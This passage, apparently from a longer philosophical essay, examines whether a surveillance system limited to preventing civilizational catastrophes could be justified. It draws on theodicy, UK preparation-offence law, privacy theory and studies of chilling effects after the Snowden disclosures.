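In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, the philosopher James Sterba starts with the victims and argues that a good God would block the final stage of horrendous wrongs, such as the moment just before a torturer begins. God would leave people free to imagine, intend and take the first steps toward such acts, and would not interfere with wrongs that had less serious results. Since horrendous wrongs are widespread, Sterba concludes that there is no such God.

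Sterba's model is a just state, which takes away people's freedom to assault others so that everyone can be free from assault. Sterba thinks the victim's freedom is more important, so even someone who cares only about freedom should favour stopping the attacker. This applies strongly to a catastrophe that would take every freedom from more than a billion people. Those killed would also lose the freedom to do wrong, which counts against Harris's remark that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival.

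Sterba also answers the idea that evil makes possible goods such as compassion, repentance and forgiveness. He argues that the people who receive these goods would morally prefer that the crime had never harmed anyone. A woman comforted by a stranger after an assault would rather the stranger had prevented it. Even a criminal who later repents would wish someone had stopped him in time.

Sterba sets the threshold for prevention far below catastrophe. His examples include kidnapping, rape and the slave trade, so his answer to the question about one death would be that a good God would prevent that too. But he does not want God to prevent every wrong. Reichenbach (2021), in *On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering*, quotes him as saying that a general attempt to prevent lesser evils would interfere with people's significant freedoms, and adds that Sterba does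 not want a police state, whether political or divine.

Reichenbach doubts that Sterba can limit God's intervention to the worst evils. Suppose evils come in levels, with the worst at level 7. Once God removes those, level 6 evils are the worst that remain, and people will ask why he permits them. Once he removes those too, they will ask about level 5. Reichenbach thinks that people judge the seriousness of suffering by comparison, so a pain that seems slight in this world might seem horrendous in a world where people normally felt none. God would eventually have to prevent every evil, and so would be running the world in detail.

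This argument is logically unconvincing, because a murder does the same harm to its victim whether or not anyone can release a plague, and Bostrom's threshold is a fixed level of harm rather than a place in a ranking. It is more plausible as a prediction about politics. If a generation grew up without catastrophes but with cameras everywhere, murder would be the worst thing the cameras recorded, and voters would want to know why nobody was using them to stop it.

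Sterba has a more detailed proposal for leaving people some responsibility. In an example of his that Reichenbach describes, a bystander sees someone kidnapping a child. If the bystander does nothing, God acts later, perhaps by having a police officer stop the car for a broken taillight. The child is safe but has been frightened for longer than necessary, and the bystander is to blame for that. Reichenbach objects that a kidnapped child's trauma is not trivial, and that it is wrong to let a child suffer it to improve a bystander's character. He is right about the child, and his objection counts against anyone who would let a crime go ahead for other people's moral benefit.

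He also thinks that people would stop bothering to help if they knew that God would always step in, and that wrongdoers would stop planning crimes that could never succeed. If surveillance stopped only catastrophes, the effect on wrongdoers would be welcome, since the aim is for people to give up planning plagues. Complacency among bystanders is a more serious worry, because a human system, unlike God, might fail. A laboratory technician who noticed that some vials were missing might assume that the cameras had seen who took them, even if they hadn't.

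### How a human system differs from God

Several differences between God and a police force weaken Sterba's comparison. Most importantly, Sterba's duty to prevent horrendous wrongs applies only when someone can do so easily and without violating anyone's rights. God could easily meet both conditions, and could prevent murders as easily as catastrophes. The panopticon, however, would cost about a trillion dollars a year and require watching everyone, which many people would regard as a violation of their rights. Sterba's argument therefore does not show that states have a duty to build it. The panopticon's defenders have to argue that the danger is great enough to justify such a difficult and intrusive measure.

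God would also never stop the wrong person. Sterba compares the wrongdoer's freedom with the victim's, and the victim's easily outweighs it. But in a fallible system, innocent people whom the police question or arrest by mistake also lose freedom, and their freedom is worth as much as anyone's. A false positive rate that people might tolerate in a system that prevents a billion deaths could be intolerable in one that prevents a single death.

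Police would also have to intervene earlier than God does in either proposal. Boër's God lets people try, and Sterba's waits until the final stage, but police who waited until a man opened a vial in an airport would be too late. They would have to stop him while he was still preparing, which would take away some of the freedom that Boër and Sterba leave alone. How much they took away would depend on how early they had to act.

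One objection to divine intervention does not apply to a state. Ekstrom asks why a perfect being would make people who want to torture others and then stop them at the last moment, when he could have given them better characters from the start. A state, as she says, has to deal with people as they are. It cannot choose what its citizens want and should not try to rewire them, so interception is a natural policy for it.

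These differences answer the question about murder better than the freedom to fall does. Most potential murderers, unlike the apocalyptic residual, care about getting caught, so deterrence already prevents many killings without any new system. A civilizational catastrophe, unlike a murder, might also leave no police to investigate it and no courts to try whoever caused it. Officers would misjudge murders more often than catastrophes, because killing is sometimes self-defence and most violent quarrels end without a death. A state can therefore intercept catastrophes and rely on ordinary law against murder without inconsistency.

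Limiting the system to catastrophes is a good answer before anyone builds it, but a weaker one afterwards. Once everyone wears a tag, sending help to the woman whose husband is strangling her would take almost no extra effort, and there is little doubt about what is happening. The rule could let victims call for help through their tags, as they can now by telephone. But she may be unable to speak, and a strict catastrophe-only limit would then leave her to die in front of a camera. The best reason to accept the limit anyway is that a system allowed to stop murders might later be used against lesser wrongs. Those who defend the limit for that reason should admit that they would be letting some people die to protect everyone else from the system.

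## Where would the line be drawn, and how early must the system act?

Enforcing a catastrophe-only limit would require a rule that officers and software could apply. The rule would have to specify which acts the police may stop and how far a person must have gone toward committing one before they may intervene.

### How smaller attacks add up

In the easy-nukes world, a rule would be useless if it let the police stop only acts that would devastate civilization by themselves. If devastation means, for example, killing 15% of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people, it would take 240 attacks that each destroyed one city and killed 5 million people. No single attack would meet the threshold, so the police would have to let all 240 go ahead. They could not treat the attacks as one large plot either because, as Bostrom points out, the attackers need not coordinate.

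Keeping a running total would hardly help. If the police could act only when the next attack would bring the total to 1.2 billion, they would stop the 240th attacker after the previous 239 had each destroyed a city.

The rule therefore has to cover smaller acts, and how small depends on how many attackers there might be. Dividing 1.2 billion by the number of attackers gives the death toll per attack at which their attacks would together reach the threshold. That toll is 150 million for eight attackers, 5 million for 240, and 150,000 for the 8,000 implied by Bostrom's figure of one in a million. Nobody can calculate the right limit with any confidence, because the number of attackers is unknown.

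A limit of 150,000 deaths is far short of the end of civilization, but Bostrom's reasoning may support it. He thinks even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent "occasional region-wide destruction".

The rule could instead cover a class of acts, such as setting off nuclear weapons, that would together devastate civilization if nobody prevented them. The police could then stop a bomb in a small town as well as one in a capital. Persson and Savulescu similarly suggest that the case for their God Machine preventing a borderline act grows stronger if people start committing it frequently.

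Almost any class of harmful acts adds up to a catastrophe if it is large enough and the period is long enough. At the present rate, murders would reach 1.2 billion in about 3,000 years. A ten-year limit would exclude murder but might still include some ordinary activities. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and millions of people who each do slight damage together devastate civilization. He thinks the police would not need to intercept them, because dangerous emissions take time to build up, governments can hold polluters accountable afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape. A class rule should therefore cover only acts that each do enormous harm and that would add up to a catastrophe within a few years.

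### What nearly everyone rejects

Bostrom's own test is whether more than 99% of people strongly disfavour an act, not how much harm it does. This avoids the problem of adding up the harm from separate attacks, because nearly everyone objects to the destruction of a city, whether or not other cities will follow. The police could therefore stop the first attacker without estimating how many more there would be.

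Bostrom offers the test as a description of what a state must be able to stop, not as a limit on what it may stop. As a limit, it would be far too wide, since it would cover murder and, in some places, unpopular beliefs. It could also be too narrow. One per cent of humanity is 80 million people, so an act that 80 million people approved of would fall outside the test, however many it killed. A nuclear first strike against a hated enemy might easily have that many supporters, which shows that the share of people who oppose an act is a poor measure of how catastrophic it would be. Bostrom would leave the danger of such a strike to global governance.

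Later in his paper, he restates the test, replacing the 99% with a very large supermajority of the population "and of power-weighted domestic stakeholders". This gives more weight to the objections of powerful people. That is a bad way to decide which acts states ought to stop, though it may be realistic about what they can enforce.

A rule that required both great harm and near-universal rejection would be better than either test alone. The harm requirement would protect people whose neighbours merely dislike what they do, and the rejection requirement would protect risky activities that many people value, such as burning fuel or studying viruses. Nobody could apply the 99% figure literally, because if two people in a hundred misread the survey question, even blowing up a city would fall short of it. A legislature would have to use its judgment to draw up a list of acts, which might include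 setting off a nuclear weapon, releasing a germ designed to spread, and breaking into the systems that control nuclear missiles.

With a list, people would know in advance what the system could stop. But the list would not include a weapon that nobody had thought of, and the legislature might have only hours to add it.

### When nobody knows how many would die

The police would also have to act before they knew whether an attack would happen or what it would do. One way to handle this is to let them act when the expected deaths (the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill) exceed a fixed figure.

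Bostrom mentions an extreme policy that a frightened state might adopt, imprisoning anyone who, according to some unreliable indicators, has a greater than 1% probability of attempting to destroy a city. For a city of 5 million, a 1% chance comes to 50,000 expected deaths. The table uses that figure as the threshold for three invented cases.

| Case | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Could the police act? |
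|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who may be planning to destroy a city | 1% | 5 million | 50,000 | Yes |
| A man about to bomb a full stadium | 90% | 40,000 | 36,000 | No |
| An experiment that might release a deadly germ | 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion | 80,000 | Yes |

The police could raid the laboratory but not the stadium, although the bomber is almost certainly a murderer and the scientist has almost certainly done nothing wrong. If an act could kill everyone on Earth, a probability of one in 160,000 is enough to reach the threshold.

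Nobody can estimate probabilities that small with much confidence. Before the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom concludes that when a physics experiment seems to have a negligible chance of destroying the planet, the analysis behind that estimate could also have a hidden flaw.

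Suppose a safety analysis finds no risk in an experiment, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is badly wrong and, if it is, one chance in 100 that the experiment kills everyone. The overall risk is then one in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. Both starting probabilities are guesses, so whoever supplied them would decide whether the laboratory stayed open.

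The rule could avoid this by covering only deliberate attacks. A catastrophe-only limit lets the police stop attempts, and a careless scientist is not attempting a catastrophe. Safety regulators can deal with dangerous experiments by ordinary means. But officers would then have to estimate the probability that someone intends harm, and a huge potential toll distorts that judgment too.

A technician might work with a germ that could kill all eight billion people. If she is as likely as anyone else to belong to the apocalyptic residual, a probability Bostrom puts at one in a million, she already represents 8,000 expected deaths. An odd remark that made her seem ten times as likely as the average person to belong to it would raise this to 80,000. The police could then arrest her even though the probability of her innocence was 99.999%.

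To prevent that, the rule needs a minimum probability as well as a minimum toll, and that probability should depend on what the police want to do. A question through the tag takes a minute of an innocent person's time, so a 1% chance might justify it. An arrest should require a much higher chance. If the minimum for an arrest were 10%, the police would have to leave the technician free when there was a 5% chance that she meant to kill everyone, which is 400 million expected deaths. They could question her and lock up the germ in the meantime, but a strict believer in expected harm would still call the rule reckless. Anyone who thinks innocent people should have some protection, however high the stakes, has to accept this kind of risk.

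### Is an arbitrary line a bad one?

Wherever the rule drew the line, someone could ask why it was at, say, 150,000 deaths and not 149,999. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, answers a similar complaint against God. He tells a story, which he presents only as a real possibility, in which God leaves many horrors in the world so that people will understand what it means to live apart from him. Preventing one more horror would not have spoiled this plan, so the victim of that horror seems to have a case against God.

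Van Inwagen replies that there is no minimum number of horrors that would serve God's purpose. He compares asking for one to asking how few raindrops could have kept nineteenth-century England fertile. Wherever God draws the line, he could have prevented one more horror without loss, so the line has to be arbitrary.

Van Inwagen also gives a human example, in which a man called Blodgett, serving ten years for assault, asks an official to release him a day early. A day in prison is a bad thing, and one day less would not noticeably weaken the deterrent, so an official who must prevent every pointless evil would have to agree. But Blodgett could then make the same request about each earlier day until he served no time at all. Van Inwagen concludes that the principle is wrong and that "You have to draw a line somewhere". Governments face the same problem with welfare spending, since another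 $1,000 would always rescue some family from misery.

Philosophers disagree about whether this defends God. Kraay (2024), in *Peter van Inwagen on gratuitous evil*, finds that three published replies fail, but adds a criticism of his own. *Vagueness and the Problem of Evil* (2021) compares God to a parent who knows a child is about to suffer, knows how to prevent it and has no good reason to allow it. It argues that such a parent is not caring for the child at that moment.

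An arbitrary line is easier to defend in a human rule. A legislature does not need any murders to happen, but it does need to limit police power, and every limit has to fall somewhere. The Blodgett example also helps to answer people who think that a system that stops anything must stop every murder. They could argue that if it may stop an attack that would kill 150,000 people, it should also stop one that would kill 149,999, and so on down to one. Each step seems too small to object to, but together the steps would turn an emergency power into everyday policing.

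Van Inwagen's argument justifies arbitrariness only in the line's exact position. It would not justify punishing serious assault with ten minutes in prison. Similarly, someone who sets the limit at 150,000 deaths need not explain why it isn't 149,999, but should explain why it isn't 1,000. One explanation is that, by the adding-up calculation, it would take 1.2 million attacks killing 1,000 people each to devastate civilization.

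An arbitrary number would mark the line better than a vague word. Jonathan Hall (2025), the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, concluded that the law could not treat "extreme" violence as a category of its own. He asked whether the category would include crossbows but not guns, and whether it would depend on the number of victims. Officers would face the same questions about "catastrophic" acts unless the rule named particular acts or figures.

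### Preparation and attempt

Even a clear list of acts does not settle when the police may step in. If an attacker needs weeks to build his device, the police can wait until he has nearly finished and there is little doubt about what he is doing. If he can build it in ten minutes, they have to act before he starts, when all he has is some glass, a battery and a metal object. Innocent people take many of the same early steps every day, such as reading, buying things and experimenting.

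Criminal liability has traditionally begun later. In England, a person is guilty of an attempt only if he intends to commit the crime and does something "more than merely preparatory". This rule can protect people who seem very dangerous. In a 1996 case, staff found a man called Geddes in the toilets of a school he had no reason to visit, and he left behind a bag containing a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil.

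Parliament has moved the line much earlier for terrorism. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, passed after the London bombings of 2005, makes it a crime to do anything to prepare for an act of terrorism with the intention of committing one or helping someone else to. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* points out that buying a map or a railway timetable can be enough, though the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 goes further. It covers collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, including by viewing it online, and does not require proof that the person planned an attack. People with a reasonable excuse, such as journalists, have a defence.

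Prosecutors often use these offences together. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Muhammad Billal* (Central Criminal Court, 2026) cover two counts of preparation and four of collecting information. The judge described a progression from extremist interest to extremist commitment and then to practical preparation, in support of Islamic State. A system that had to stop people at the first stage would be acting only on their interest in extremism.

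Both preparation of this kind and the wider legal definition of terrorism require a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, which some would-be mass killers do not have. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, Hall recommended a new offence to cover such killers. According to Hello Rayo's *New offence over planning mass killings recommended following Southport murders*, it would apply to anyone who intends to kill two or more people and makes any preparation to do so, again with a maximum sentence of life. BBC News' *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier* reported that the government planned such an offence, and gave the example of Nicholas Prosper, who had been planning a school shooting before police caught him for murdering his family.

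The proposal sets the threshold at two deaths rather than 1.2 billion. If a state may act against preparations for a double murder, there seems to be little reason to make it wait longer when someone is preparing to release a plague.

### How much an early step can prove

The best argument for offences of preparation is that waiting for an attempt may leave no time to stop it. Persson and Savulescu assume that people think it good to anticipate terrorist attacks and stop them early. Requiring intention also protects the innocent, at least in principle, because a tourist who buys the same map as a terrorist commits no crime under section 5.

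The earlier the police act, the more they must rely on evidence of what someone is thinking. Investigators search phones and computers for what they call "mindset material", such as manifestos and videos. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation warns that inferring a person's beliefs from this material always involves a leap, since someone may read it without being persuaded, and someone fascinated by famous terrorist murders may care more about the gore than the cause. The inference is safer if the person has shared the material or added comments.

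The attack itself is often the best evidence of the attacker's purpose. In 2018 Salih Khater drove into pedestrians and cyclists near Parliament and then at police officers guarding it. Nobody found clear evidence of why he did it, but the judge inferred a terrorist purpose from his choice of target and the way he copied earlier attacks. An officer who had watched Khater set out in his car would have had much less evidence of that purpose.

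The problem gets worse as weapons become easier to make. Making a bomb once required secret knowledge, usually from a terrorist organization, so the ability to make one was good evidence of terrorism. Hall accepts that this inference is weakening because instructions are now widely available online. He is discussing a bomber's cause, not whether a bomb is dangerous, but a similar problem would arise with a black ball. If anyone could learn by accident how to make the weapon, that knowledge would be very weak evidence of what a person meant to do.

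Acting early also stops people who would have stopped themselves. Suppose 100 people buy the parts for a weapon and mean to use it, but only ten would go through with it. If police act at the time of purchase, they prevent ten attacks but also take away the other 90 people's chance to turn back. A catastrophe-only limit therefore takes away more of the freedom to fall than it seems to, because it also affects people who would never have caused a catastrophe. If each of the ten attacks would destroy a city, it is still worth stopping all 100 people, but imprisoning them all for life would be much harder to justify.

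Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, two Oxford legal scholars, study laws of this kind under the name "preventive justice". Their 2013 definition, written with Patrick Tomlin and quoted in a thesis by Hulme, includes criminalizing "ordinarily harmless and seemingly innocent behaviour" so that the authorities can intervene early. Ashworth and Zedner's 2014 book, *Preventive Justice*, examines how far a state may go in doing this. Chalmers (2015), reviewing the book, observes that theories of criminal law have difficulty accommodating prevention because they mostly concern how a state should respond to crimes. Prevent Watch, a group critical of the British government's Prevent programme against extremism, summarizes a 2019 article by Zedner and Ashworth as a warning that increasingly coercive preventive measures threaten civil liberties.

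*Democratic limits to preventive criminal law* argues on more political grounds that citizens must be independent of their government to hold it to account, and that offences of pure preparation undermine this independence. On this view, the danger comes from taking a liberal principle too far, not from voters who care too little about liberty. The objection resembles Harris's worry about standing as an equal, and it would apply even if the police never arrested the wrong person.

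Unlike these laws, the panopticon could stop people without convicting them. An officer could take away a man's flask and send him home, so the complaint that a life sentence is too harsh for buying a map would not apply. But a court must be sure of someone's intention before convicting him of preparing terrorism, and it has months to examine the evidence, while an officer watching a screen might have to guess that intention in minutes.

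Restricting access to weapons reduces the need to guess who intends to use them. Hall notes that Britain's main protection against school shootings is gun control, not terrorism law, and that reliable 3D-printed guns would change the situation completely. As long as guns are hard to get, the police can concentrate on people who try to get one. If anyone could print a gun at home, the police would have to look for signs of intent in what people read, said and bought.

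## What does being watched cost people who plan no harm?

Even if the police may intervene only to prevent a catastrophe, the cameras have to record everyone all the time, because nobody knows in advance who will attempt one. To check that a man at his kitchen table is not connecting a battery to a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, the system has to monitor the table, so it also records him opening a bank statement, taking his pills and arguing with his wife.

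Suppose 8,000 plotters each spend three weeks of the year preparing an attack. About one day of footage in 17 million would then show a plotter at work. The rest would show people the system had no authority to stop. Most of them would never hear from a freedom officer, but they might still lose something by being watched.

In Bostrom's design, software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Human supervisors and other software check what the officers do. These protections limit what officers see, but the sorting software still processes everything recorded.

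### What privacy protects

The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that people need privacy to have different kinds of relationships. A woman might joke with a colleague, describe her symptoms to a doctor and confide in her sister. She and her sister are close partly because her sister hears things the others don't.

Privacy also lets people try things they are not ready to defend. A teenager can read about a religion her parents hate, and workers can discuss a strike before their employer knows about it. The legal scholar Neil Richards calls the freedom to read, think and communicate privately "intellectual privacy", and considers it essential to self-government. Some jobs depend on privacy too. For example, clients tell lawyers the truth only if they expect the lawyers to keep it confidential.

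Scholars disagree about what a right to privacy protects. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, called it a right "to be let alone". Alan Westin (1967) thought of privacy as control over what others learn about you. Ruth Gavison (1980) argued that people lose privacy when others gain access to them by learning about them, paying attention to them or getting physically close. Helen Nissenbaum holds that information should follow the norms of the setting it comes from, so a doctor may pass a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

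Judith Jarvis Thomson (1975) doubted that there was a separate right to privacy. She argued that someone who uses an X-ray device to look at a picture in your safe violates your rights over the picture, and that other invasions of privacy violate other familiar rights, such as rights over your own body.

On most of these accounts, a compulsory tag infringes people's rights. Wearers do not control the recordings, the tag hangs on their bodies and films their homes, and what a patient tells her doctor goes to a police system. This is less certain on Gavison's account, because it may matter whether anyone looks at the recordings.

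### Would God violate a right to privacy?

Persson and Savulescu suggest that there may be no right to privacy. They expect people to object that the God Machine violates this right by knowing what is in everyone's mind. They reply that an omniscient God would know just as much, yet "the complaint that God violates the right to privacy is never heard". If people had this right, God would violate it simply by being omniscient, so he could not also be perfectly good. They say that perhaps we should reject the right instead, in which case the machine does not violate it either.

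People have complained about being watched by God. In the Bible, Job asks how long it will be before God looks away and leaves him alone. Nietzsche tells of a little girl who hears that God is present everywhere and thinks it indecent. But such complaints are rare, and that needs explaining.

One explanation is that the right to privacy forbids choosing to watch. God, as most believers think of him, cannot help knowing everything, but a government that puts cameras in bedrooms chooses to watch. God could then be omniscient and perfectly good even if people had a right to privacy, while the government would still be violating it. Another explanation is that God's knowledge has none of the usual consequences. He does not gossip or blackmail anyone, and no staff have access to what he knows.

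Persson and Savulescu consider a version of this second reply, which says that people can trust God because he is incorruptible, while the machine might malfunction. They answer that a God who allows people to torture children may not be perfectly good, that nobody knows what he might allow next, and that the machine could be more reliable.

That answer damages their own argument. If believers accept God's watching because they mistakenly trust him, their silence results from that mistake and is no evidence of whether they have a right to privacy.

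Persson and Savulescu don't need such a strong claim. They could treat privacy as they treat freedom, and argue that sparing the victims matters more. Privacy would still be a right even if saving a billion lives outweighed it, and it would count heavily against watching everyone when the danger was remote.

### How people behave when they feel watched

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but most people had not known about it, so researchers could compare what people did before and after they found out. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" for people avoiding lawful activities because they fear being watched.

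In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell from about 2.8 million before the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance to 2.2 million afterwards, a drop of roughly 19%.

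Fear of surveillance cannot explain all of that, because total visits to English Wikipedia fell by 15% in June 2013. Penney excluded one unusual article, on Hamas, and used a statistical model to estimate that views of the other 47 immediately fell by just under 25%. Subtracting the general fall leaves a drop of about ten percentage points.

He also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles about domestic security agencies, which should not have worried readers. Traffic to the first group fell by 26% and to the second by 19%, though the second fall was not statistically significant. After he corrected for the way each month's traffic resembles the last, the figures were 25% and 7%. The estimated size of the chilling effect therefore depends a good deal on the statistical method.

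Whether the drop in views lasted depends on whether the Hamas article is included, because its readership soared during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. When it is excluded, monthly views rose by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures and fell by 26,000 a month afterwards, but when it is included, the trend did not change significantly. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 also complicates the comparison, since it probably sent people to articles about terrorism and so made the following months look low.

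Penney had no true control group because PRISM potentially affected everyone. He also could not tell whether readers had found the same information elsewhere. He later relied on the study in the *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), filed in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the agency. That gives him some stake in the result, though anyone can check the page views.

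In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) tracked Google searches for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the user into trouble. After the Snowden disclosures, searches fell by roughly 10% for terms that raters thought more likely than average to cause trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that raters thought might cause trouble with a friend.

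Marthews and Tucker repeated the test on 2012 data, using a date in early June, and found no such fall, so the time of year does not explain the result. But Google publishes a relative index, not a count, so nobody can say how many searches disappeared. Tucker explained in a letter, which Lawfare published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes 2014), that an earlier version of the paper put the American fall at about 5%. She had expected no effect, while Marthews, who ran an advocacy group, had expected one. People shared a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change.

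Surveys also suggest that a minority reacted. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of American adults had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the disclosures. Marthews and Tucker cite a survey by PEN, a writers' organization, in which 28% of the members who responded had censored themselves, though worried writers may have been more likely to respond. The changes may have been brief. According to Penney, Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and found that privacy behaviour changed immediately but that the changes "faded quickly".

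Almost all of this lost reading and searching must have been innocent. Suppose fear caused the whole fall of about 527,000 Wikipedia views a month, and one in 10,000 of those views would have come from somebody dangerous, a rate a hundred times Bostrom's figure for the general population. Dangerous people would then account for about 53 of the lost views each month. Scaring people away from this material would also do little to prevent catastrophe, because fear does not deter the apocalyptic residual.

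These studies measured reactions to news about a distant agency. A camera around the neck might have a much stronger effect, or people might get used to it, as they have to cameras in shops. East Germany provides evidence about heavier surveillance over a longer period. Its secret police, the Stasi, had nearly 200,000 informers by the end. The panopticon would record everyone, while East Germany kept dossiers on only a little more than a third of its population, according to Marthews and Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017).

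In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied how this spying affected people after German reunification. The number of informers depended partly on decisions by the Stasi's district offices, so it could differ considerably between neighbouring places on opposite sides of a district border. The economists compared such places. Where there had been more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less, had lower incomes and were more exposed to unemployment.

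Comparing neighbours is much more convincing than comparing distant regions, but it cannot separate the effects of being watched from those of what the Stasi did with its information, which included ruining careers and sending people to prison. Its informers were often colleagues or friends, which gave people good reason to stop trusting them. A catastrophe-only panopticon that kept to its rule would not punish people in these ways or use their friends as informers, so the German results are better evidence about surveillance used for repression than about cameras alone.

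### Is privacy lost if only a machine looks?

In the panopticon, software would do nearly all the watching. If it found no weapon and deleted the footage at once, no human would learn what the wearer had been doing. The American judge Richard Posner defended this sort of sifting in 2005, arguing that a computer cannot invade privacy because it is not sentient. He thought such sifting even protects privacy, because it keeps most private data away from intelligence officers.

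The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), when it allowed police to walk a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop because a sniff reveals only drugs that nobody has a right to possess. A tag that flagged only weapons would be similarly limited in what it revealed. But the tag would also go into people's bedrooms, and in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) the Court ruled that officers had carried out a search when they brought a dog onto the porch of a house to sniff for drugs.

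The security expert Bruce Schneier points out that people don't mind undressing in front of a dog, because the dog cannot tell anybody. A computer can pass on what it records, so its lack of feelings is not much comfort.

The opposing view is that people lose something simply by being judged by the machine. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* raises the worry that algorithmic filters give everything some scrutiny, even though nobody is actively watching everyone. The panopticon's software would continually judge each person's behaviour, and could bring in an officer if it found that behaviour unacceptable. A wearer who knew this might give up home chemistry or avoid joking about bombs, even if no person ever saw her footage.

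People seem to object more to being monitored by algorithms than by other people. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, compared the two in four experiments. In two of them, participants had to come up with ideas, and those monitored by an algorithm criticized the monitoring more and performed worse. In the largest, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and they objected less to the algorithm if its purpose was to help them improve rather than evaluate them. The experiments used short tasks and imagined jobs, and the monitoring measured how well people worked. Software that looked only for weapons might bother people less, if they believed it did nothing else.

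Posner's argument works for harms that require somebody to find out, such as embarrassment or blackmail, but not for the pressure to look innocent, which depends on what the software can trigger. A narrow, well-publicized rule about what the software flags would reduce that pressure. Deleting the footage would not reduce it much, because the flagging happens before the deletion.

It would also be hard to build a panopticon that kept no records. If a bomb needed one unmistakable arrangement of parts, software could check each moment separately and store nothing. But someone growing a germ might buy flasks in March, order a sample in April and start work in May, each for an apparently good reason. The system would need its records from March to detect the pattern. Fairness also requires records, since a wearer who wants to challenge an arrest needs the footage that led to it.

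### A journalist meets a source

Suppose a reporter meets a government scientist in a café. The scientist has documents showing that her laboratory lost several vials of a dangerous virus and covered it up. Both women wear tags that flag only weapons, and the software deletes everything else within a minute. If all goes well, it detects two people drinking coffee and passing an envelope, and no official learns that they met.

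The scientist cannot know that all will go well, because she has to trust the government's promise about deletion while she is exposing its lies about the vials. The reporter can promise not to name her, but can no longer promise that nobody else is listening, because they cannot take off their tags to talk in private.

They are discussing a missing virus, how it spreads and who had keys to the freezer, which is the sort of conversation a weapons filter should flag. An officer might listen for ten minutes, correctly decide that nobody is planning an attack, and close the case, but by then he would know that a scientist was talking to the press. Hiding her face and name would not protect her much if she said she was one of only four people with keys.

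If each such meeting had a 1% chance of attracting an officer, a reporter who held twenty of them would have an 18% chance of being overheard at least once. Many sources would stay silent at much lower odds, because they could lose their jobs. O'Neal (2015) reviewed studies of surveillance in the United States after 2001 and found evidence that it had already changed what people published and whom they talked to. If the scientist says nothing, the public does not learn about the missing vials, and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

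Governments could exempt journalists and lawyers from wearing tags at work, but plotters would then meet in their offices. A better compromise would be rooms without cameras or microphones, where a scanner at the door checked only for weapons and dangerous materials. The scanner would detect a bomb with distinctive parts, but it wouldn't stop people from using the room to plan an attack.

### What people might gain

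Bostrom thinks surveillance could have benefits besides preventing catastrophes. It could reduce crime, make harsh punishments less necessary, and build trust that lets new kinds of social and economic activity flourish.

Surveillance could allow shorter prison sentences by making detection more certain. If police catch one burglar in ten and each gets a year in prison, a burglar can expect about five weeks in prison per burglary. If cameras helped police catch every burglar, a five-week sentence would keep the expected punishment about the same. Far fewer people would spend years in prison if legislators shortened sentences to match, which would be a large gain in freedom. Victims would gain even more, since fear of crime also keeps people from living as they like.

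Limiting the surveillance to catastrophes would give up nearly all of these gains, along with the savings on police and prisons. Everyone would lose about as much privacy as under a system that also caught burglars, but would be protected only from catastrophe. People who mainly care about safety would therefore have less reason to accept the surveillance.

The claim about trust is less certain. Cameras can help strangers do business. A landlord who knows the police will catch a thief can let a room to someone he has never met, but he is relying on the cameras rather than the tenant. People normally learn whom to trust by seeing how others behave when they could get away with something, and full surveillance would give them fewer chances to do so. The East German evidence shows that surveillance can destroy trust, though the Stasi's informers were secret, whereas everyone would wear a visible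 tag.

How much people would lose also depends on what would happen without the system. A survivor in Bostrom's easy-nukes world might have more privacy under software that ignored everything except bombs than among neighbours who earned rewards for reporting him. But most people today can close a door and talk without anyone listening, and the tag would take that away.

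## What would keep the system limited to catastrophes?

People who accept the cameras because they will only be used to stop catastrophes are relying on that limit to last. Even if the limit lasted, it might not be enough under the political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. He thinks people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them, because somebody could.

### The benevolent master

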